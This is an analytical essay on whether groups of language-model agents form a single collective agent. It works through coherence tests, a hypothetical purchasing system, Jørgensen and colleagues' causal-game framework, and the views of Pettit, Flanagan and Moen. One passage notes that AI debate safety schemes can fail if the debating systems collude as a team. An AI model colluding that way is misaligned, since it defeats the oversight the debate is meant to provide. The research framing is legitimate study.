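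In another experiment, memory had more influence than the written persona. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports two transplants in a simulated world of 50 agents, in which an agent kept its own persona but received another agent's memories and conversation history. In all 88 turns across the two transplants, the agent's account of what it was doing was closer to the account given by an unaltered copy of the memory donor than to the one given by an unaltered copy of itself. The two experiments differ on which text matters more, but in both, the agent's identity changed with the text it received while the underlying model stayed the same.

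The quality of the text also matters. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents passed what they had learned to successors in written notes. A chain of eight agents got only about as far as one continuous agent did in four turns. Notes written by an agent that could read the full record recovered most of the loss. For the purchasing system, a note that reads only "sign with B" would be poor because it leaves out that the decision depended on an audit.

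A good constitution is not enough to make a group stable. All five towns in *Emergence World* began with the same one, which prohibited theft and violence. The town of Claude agents recorded no such crimes and added 32 articles, while every agent in the Grok town was dead within four days. Memory can also change which agents have influence in a group. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents formed coalitions and returned favours only when their memory lasted from one task to the next.

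An investigator could test how much of the group's consistency depends on the document by changing it. Suppose the purchasing system's file says that the agents chose B for its fast delivery and will sign if B passes its audit. Overnight, the investigator replaces B with C in the final instruction but leaves the reasons unchanged. If the agents sign with C, their apparent consistency on other days may come only from following the file's last line. If they notice that the instruction no longer fits the reasons and go back to B, something in the group is checking its decisions against one another, as Rovane's account requires. The investigator would also need to give the altered file to a single model, because it might catch the mistake on its own.

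## Does passing the tests show that a group is one agent?

Suppose the purchasing system passes every test. Its choices among suppliers never form a cycle, and they stay the same when the question is reworded or the agents speak in a different order. No trader can lead it into a sure loss, and on Friday it signs the contract it planned on Monday. One could argue that the system is therefore probably a single agent, because a single rational agent removes conflicts among its own attitudes and so tends to make coherent choices, as this system does.

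This argument is weaker the more often a group that is not a single agent would also pass. The table gives three examples, each assuming a 50% chance before the test that the system is one agent. The pass rates are hypothetical, and all figures are percentages.

| Pass rate if one agent | Pass rate if not | Chance of one agent after a pass | Chance of one agent after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
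| 90 | 5 | 95 | 10 |
| 30 | 5 | 86 | 42 |

The test in the first row is too easy, so a pass means little. In the second row, most disunited groups fail, and either result is informative. The test in the third row is so hard that even a single agent usually fails it. A pass still counts strongly for unity, but a fail hardly counts against it.

### Passing without unity

A group can pass the tests because one member is a dictator. In that case the single agent is that member, not the whole group, and the other members could report nonsense without changing any contract.

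Copies of one model that rank the suppliers alike can also pass the tests, even though they had no conflict to settle. They would give the same answers if they worked separately for three unconnected firms. To find out whether the group can settle a conflict, the investigator has to create one, for example by giving one copy a different goal.

The tests can also miss differences between members. A couple whose balance of power never changes buys like a single buyer, and a committee in which every member has a veto never accepts a sure loss, even if the members agree on almost nothing.

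Some tests are so easy that almost any group passes. If coin tosses decide each pairwise choice among three suppliers, the choices form a cycle 25 per cent of the time. If three voters with random rankings decide by majority, a cycle appears only 5.6 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one cycle, the investigator needs 11 separate sets of three suppliers with coin tosses and 53 with the voters. A test that seems demanding when compared with coin tosses can therefore be very easy for a group whose members have nothing in common except a voting rule.

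### Any behaviour maximises something

No utility function over A, B and C fits a system that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. But one does fit if the options are described more finely, as "A when B was the alternative", "A when C was the alternative", and so on. The three choices then involve six options, each of which appears only once. If the three options the system chose get a utility of 1 and the three it rejected get 0, every choice maximises utility. Six of the eight possible patterns of choices fit a ranking of the original three options, but all eight fit a ranking of the six finer ones, so no system can fail the test.

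A utility function that gives every outcome the same number fits any behaviour but predicts nothing, so Jørgensen and colleagues require a non-trivial agent to change its way of deciding when its circumstances change. As worded, this condition excludes only systems that never adapt. A system that adopted a new and arbitrary way of choosing whenever prices changed would meet it while still maximising a constant function. The condition also needs to require that the utility function rule out some of the things the system could have done.

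Fine-grained descriptions are sometimes legitimate. If C cut its price on Wednesday, "C at the new price" is a different option from the one the system turned down on Monday. An investigator can prevent abuse by fixing the list of options before the test and including each one in several questions. The descriptions should include only features that the system's instructions give it a reason to care about, such as price and delivery date, and not the order in which the agents spoke.

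### Failing despite unity

People are the standard example of single agents, yet they often fail these tests. In the Bonn experiment, only 4 of 16 individuals were fully consistent on the common ratio problem. If one failure showed that a chooser was not a single agent, most of those students would not be single agents. Single language models also fail, often because of the order of the options, and one model's choices can look like those of a group whose members rank the options differently. So a group may fail strong stochastic transitivity for reasons other than having several members.

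A group can also fall short of acting as one agent although its members want exactly the same thing. Jørgensen and colleagues give an abstract example that also works with purchasing. Two agents each choose between an old ordering system and a new one, and they share one utility function:

| | Second uses old | Second uses new |
|---|---|---|
| First uses old | 1 | 0 |
| First uses new | 0 | 2 |

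A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick the new system for both. But if two agents are both using the old system, neither can do better by switching alone. If each gives its best response to what the other is doing, the pair may keep using the old system, so by the paper's definition it is not a collective agent. If each agent instead chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt, both pick the new system and the pair does count as one agent. Whether a group counts as one agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about one another as well as on what they want.

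### Agency as successful prediction

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent when one can predict what it does by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal, rather than looking for shared intentions or a group mind. They accept that agency may involve more than this.

The formal tool is the causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. A second layer shows how each agent would change its way of deciding if the payoffs or the other agents' ways of deciding changed. The investigator draws a detailed diagram with all the members and a simple one in which the group is a single decision maker, then writes a dictionary for translating between them. The simple diagram is a valid summary if making a change in the detailed diagram and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change first and working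 out the result in the simple diagram.

One of their theorems shows that if no member ever changes its way of deciding in response to changes elsewhere, the group is not a non-trivial agent either, provided that the simple diagram keeps separate all the inputs that the detailed one does. They suggest that results of this kind could support safety schemes in which two AI systems argue against each other, since such schemes can fail if the debaters act as a team.

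The simulation of five countries and 1,000 citizens puts the idea into numbers. Each citizen gains from the pollution of their own country, up to a point, and loses from the world's total. If q is the country's pollution and Q the world's, the citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where a, b and d vary between citizens. The researchers lowered a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would pollute once every country was responding to the others.

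In the simple model, each country has one utility function of the same form, with its own A, B and D. A country that maximises this function, taking the others' pollution as given, will pollute

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of changes to predict each country's new value of A/B from the citizens' new preferences. The table shows its average errors on 500 other sets, summed over the five countries.

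| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, assuming no change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, citizens report their utility functions, and the country picks the pollution level with the highest total utility. Payments give citizens a reason to report honestly. A sum of functions of this form has the same form, so the country maximises a single utility function, and a perfect translation would have removed all of the error. The remaining 5 per cent comes from the network's imperfect learning. This makes the figure for median voting more impressive, since the translation removes only 95 per cent of the error even for a country that fits the model exactly.

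With a random dictator, most of the error comes from the lottery. Even assuming no change is almost four times as inaccurate as it is under the other two rules. Yet once the lottery has picked a dictator, the country's utility function is the dictator's, which has exactly the right form. The country therefore behaves like a single agent within each round, but that agent changes from one round to the next.

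The predictive standard can't distinguish a united group from a dictatorship. If one citizen ruled a country permanently, the simple model would fit that country exactly, even though nobody else had any say.

### What prediction adds and what it assumes

A coherence score describes choices that a group has already made. The simulation instead tests how the group's choices change when its members' preferences change, in cases not used to fit the model. It also produces a utility function that describes the group's goal. A purchasing system could have a CCEI of 0.98 whether it puts security or price first, so the firm would need a fitted utility function to predict which supplier the system will favour next year.

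But the assumption of no change is an easy rival to beat, and the simple model had a great deal of freedom. The network saw the changes to all 1,000 citizens and could give each country any value of A/B. For any five pollution levels whatsoever, some set of five values reproduces them. Rearranging the formula gives

A/B = 2(q + (D/B)Q)

so the network only has to output these values. Treating the countries as agents therefore excluded no pattern of pollution. A country that polluted more the less its citizens wanted it to would have fitted just as well, as long as it did so predictably. The reductions of 95.0 and 88.6 per cent show that a network could predict pollution from the citizens' preferences. They do not show that the assumption of agency did any of the work.

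A stricter version would let each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. The model could then fail, because when preferences changed only abroad, a country's pollution would have to fall by exactly D/B for each unit rise in the world's total. Training a second network to predict pollution directly, without utility functions, would also help show whether the agent model predicts better or learns from fewer examples.

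The detailed model has 3,000 numbers describing the citizens and the simple one has ten describing the countries, but the network that translates between them has about 260,000 adjustable numbers. The method also assumes that changing the citizens' a does not change any country's D/B. This is true for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism but has to be checked for other voting rules.

Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying their framework to groups of language models but report no experiments on such groups. For the purchasing system, an investigator could tell the cost agent that the budget is 2, 5 or 10 per cent tighter, vary the other agents' instructions in a similar way, and then try to predict the contracts from one formula that weighs cost, speed and security.

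### Does a group agent have to be rational?

Pettit requires more than successful prediction. In a 2014 article, he argues that in practice people recognise groups as agents by engaging with them. A supplier, for example, makes agreements with a firm, holds the firm to them, and complains when it contradicts itself. Pettit also requires a group to stay coherent across situations. A purchasing system that is coherent only when the cost agent speaks first, or only on the questions in the test, would not meet this condition.

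List and Pettit also argue that a group agent is something over and above its members. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, sets out their argument and reaches a different conclusion from the same starting point. Apart from dictatorship, no simple rule for combining the members' attitudes always produces group intentions that fit the group's beliefs. People still attribute intentions to groups, and both sides assume they are right to. So some group intentions either do not fit the group's beliefs or do not follow from the members' attitudes by any rule. List and Pettit hold that group agents are rational, so they conclude that some group intentions do not follow by a rule, and therefore that nobody can reduce the group's attitudes to those of its members.

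Flanagan rejects what he sees as an unstated premise of the argument, that people could identify a group's intention without relying on a rule. A person can tell others what she intends without their knowing anything about her brain, but a group cannot speak for itself, because its spokesperson is just another person reporting what the group has decided. People can learn what a court or a board intends only by applying its decision rule to the members' votes. If group intentions must follow by a rule, he concludes, they cannot be wholly rational. He calls group agency "non-rational", which is stronger than the claim he defends.

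His example is a lawsuit that the US Supreme Court allowed to proceed in 1949 by five votes to four. Three of the five relied on one argument and two on another, and a majority of the court rejected each argument. A dissenting justice, Felix Frankfurter, complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", but lawyers still say that the court decided the case.

Flanagan still treats transitivity as a minimum condition for a group intention, because people find it hard to say that a group intends anything when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. On his view, some coherence tests therefore matter more than others. If the purchasing agents agree by majority that B is fast and secure enough but vote not to sign, the firm has still made a decision, although it does not fit the firm's beliefs. If their votes on suppliers form a cycle, there is no decision to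 attribute to the firm.

List and Pettit describe how groups can repair such conflicts by taking a further vote on which judgment to give up. Flanagan notes that this vote can itself produce a cycle when there are three or more ways to restore consistency. The purchasing agents could sign after all, decide that B is too slow, or decide that B is insecure. If each agent prefers a different repair and their full rankings follow the pattern of the original supplier example, this vote has no winner either.

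Flanagan's argument seems weaker for AI systems than for courts. He thinks that behaviour without testimony can reveal an attitude such as anger, but not a decision to offer a particular contract. But an investigator can rerun the purchasing system hundreds of times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a court, and learn what the system is disposed to sign without knowing how the agents reach agreement. Flanagan could reply that somebody must first decide whose output counts as the system's decision, and that this is already a rule. However, a rule that the coordinator's signature counts does not make the decision a fixed function of the three agents' rankings.

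Moen argues in *Groups as fictional agents* that only individuals are real agents, though group agency may be a useful fiction. He claims that how individuals interact within groups can explain what List and Pettit attribute to the group. The five countries fit this description well, because the citizens and the voting rule determine everything in the simulation. Treating each country as an agent is a shortcut for someone who cannot do the full calculation.

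A useful fiction may predict as well as the truth, so accurate predictions can't settle the dispute. But Moen's view does provide a rival model. An investigator can measure how each purchasing agent responds to the others' messages, simulate the group from those measurements, and compare the simulation's forecasts with those of a single utility function. If the simulation predicts much better, there is little reason to describe the system as one agent. If the single function predicts nearly as well with far fewer parameters, it is at least a good summary of the group's behavior, whether or not the group is really one agent.

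### Comparisons that make a pass informative

An investigator can rule out most of the ways of passing without unity by giving the same questions to other choosers.

Testing each member separately shows whether the group is consistent only because its members are. The most useful questions are those on which the members disagree. If the group sides with the security agent on 20 out of 20 such questions, that agent is very probably deciding for everyone. The investigator should also apply the voting rule to the members' separate answers. If the result always matches the group's choice, the vote alone is enough to explain the group's record, and its discussions may have contributed nothing.

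Groups also do more work per question than a single model that answers once. Three agents that each speak in four rounds write 12 messages, and extra reasoning might make any model more consistent. The fair comparison is with one model that has all three agents' instructions and the same amount of computation, which it can use for drafts and self-criticism. Matching the total amount of text read and written is better than matching the number of messages, because each agent in a group also reads the others' messages. If the single model is just as coherent, the division into several agents does not explain the group's coherence. The group could still be unified, since the single model may be unified too.

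Simulated random choosers show whether the questions are hard enough to fail. A tougher comparison is a random-dictator group, which has the same members but uses a lottery to pick who answers each question. The lottery must be repeated for every question, because a member who answered a whole round would never produce a cycle. With the purchasing agents' original rankings, the lottery group makes each of the three choices in the cycle two-thirds of the time. The chance of a cycle in a round of three questions is therefore 8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other, or one-third in total. The lottery group passes 67 per cent of rounds, although nothing in it reconciles the members' aims, while the same agents voting by majority fail every round. A real group has to beat the lottery group, not just the majority vote, before its score suggests that it resolves conflicts.

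The remaining comparisons change the group itself. If the investigator replaces the security agent with a second cost agent and no contract changes, the security agent probably had no influence. If the contracts shift towards cheaper suppliers and remain coherent, the group's coherence did not depend on one lucky combination of members. The investigator can also shift influence without changing the members, for example by giving a different agent the final decision, to see whether the coherence depended on a fixed balance of power. A group that has settled on a view of its own should make the same choices whichever member announces them.

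A made-up example shows how the comparisons work together. The agents have their original rankings, and each chooser answers 40 rounds of questions about A, B and C.

| Chooser | Rounds without a cycle |
|---|---|
| Random choosers | 75% |
| Each member alone | 100% |
| Majority vote on members' separate answers | 0% |
| Random-dictator group | 67% |
| One model with the same computation | 95% |
| The group, same agent always has the last word | 95% |
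| The group, random agent has the last word on each question | 67% |

The group looks unified in the first six rows, but the last row suggests that one agent may be making the decisions. The group scores 95 per cent, far above the lottery group's 67, and voting cannot explain its success. Chance is unlikely to produce so wide a gap with 40 rounds each, though reliably telling 95 from 90 per cent would take more than 400 rounds of each. But when the agents take turns speaking last, the group does no better than a lottery, which is what would happen if the last speaker simply decided. If so, the 95 per cent reflects the coherence of one agent, and the other two contributed little to it.
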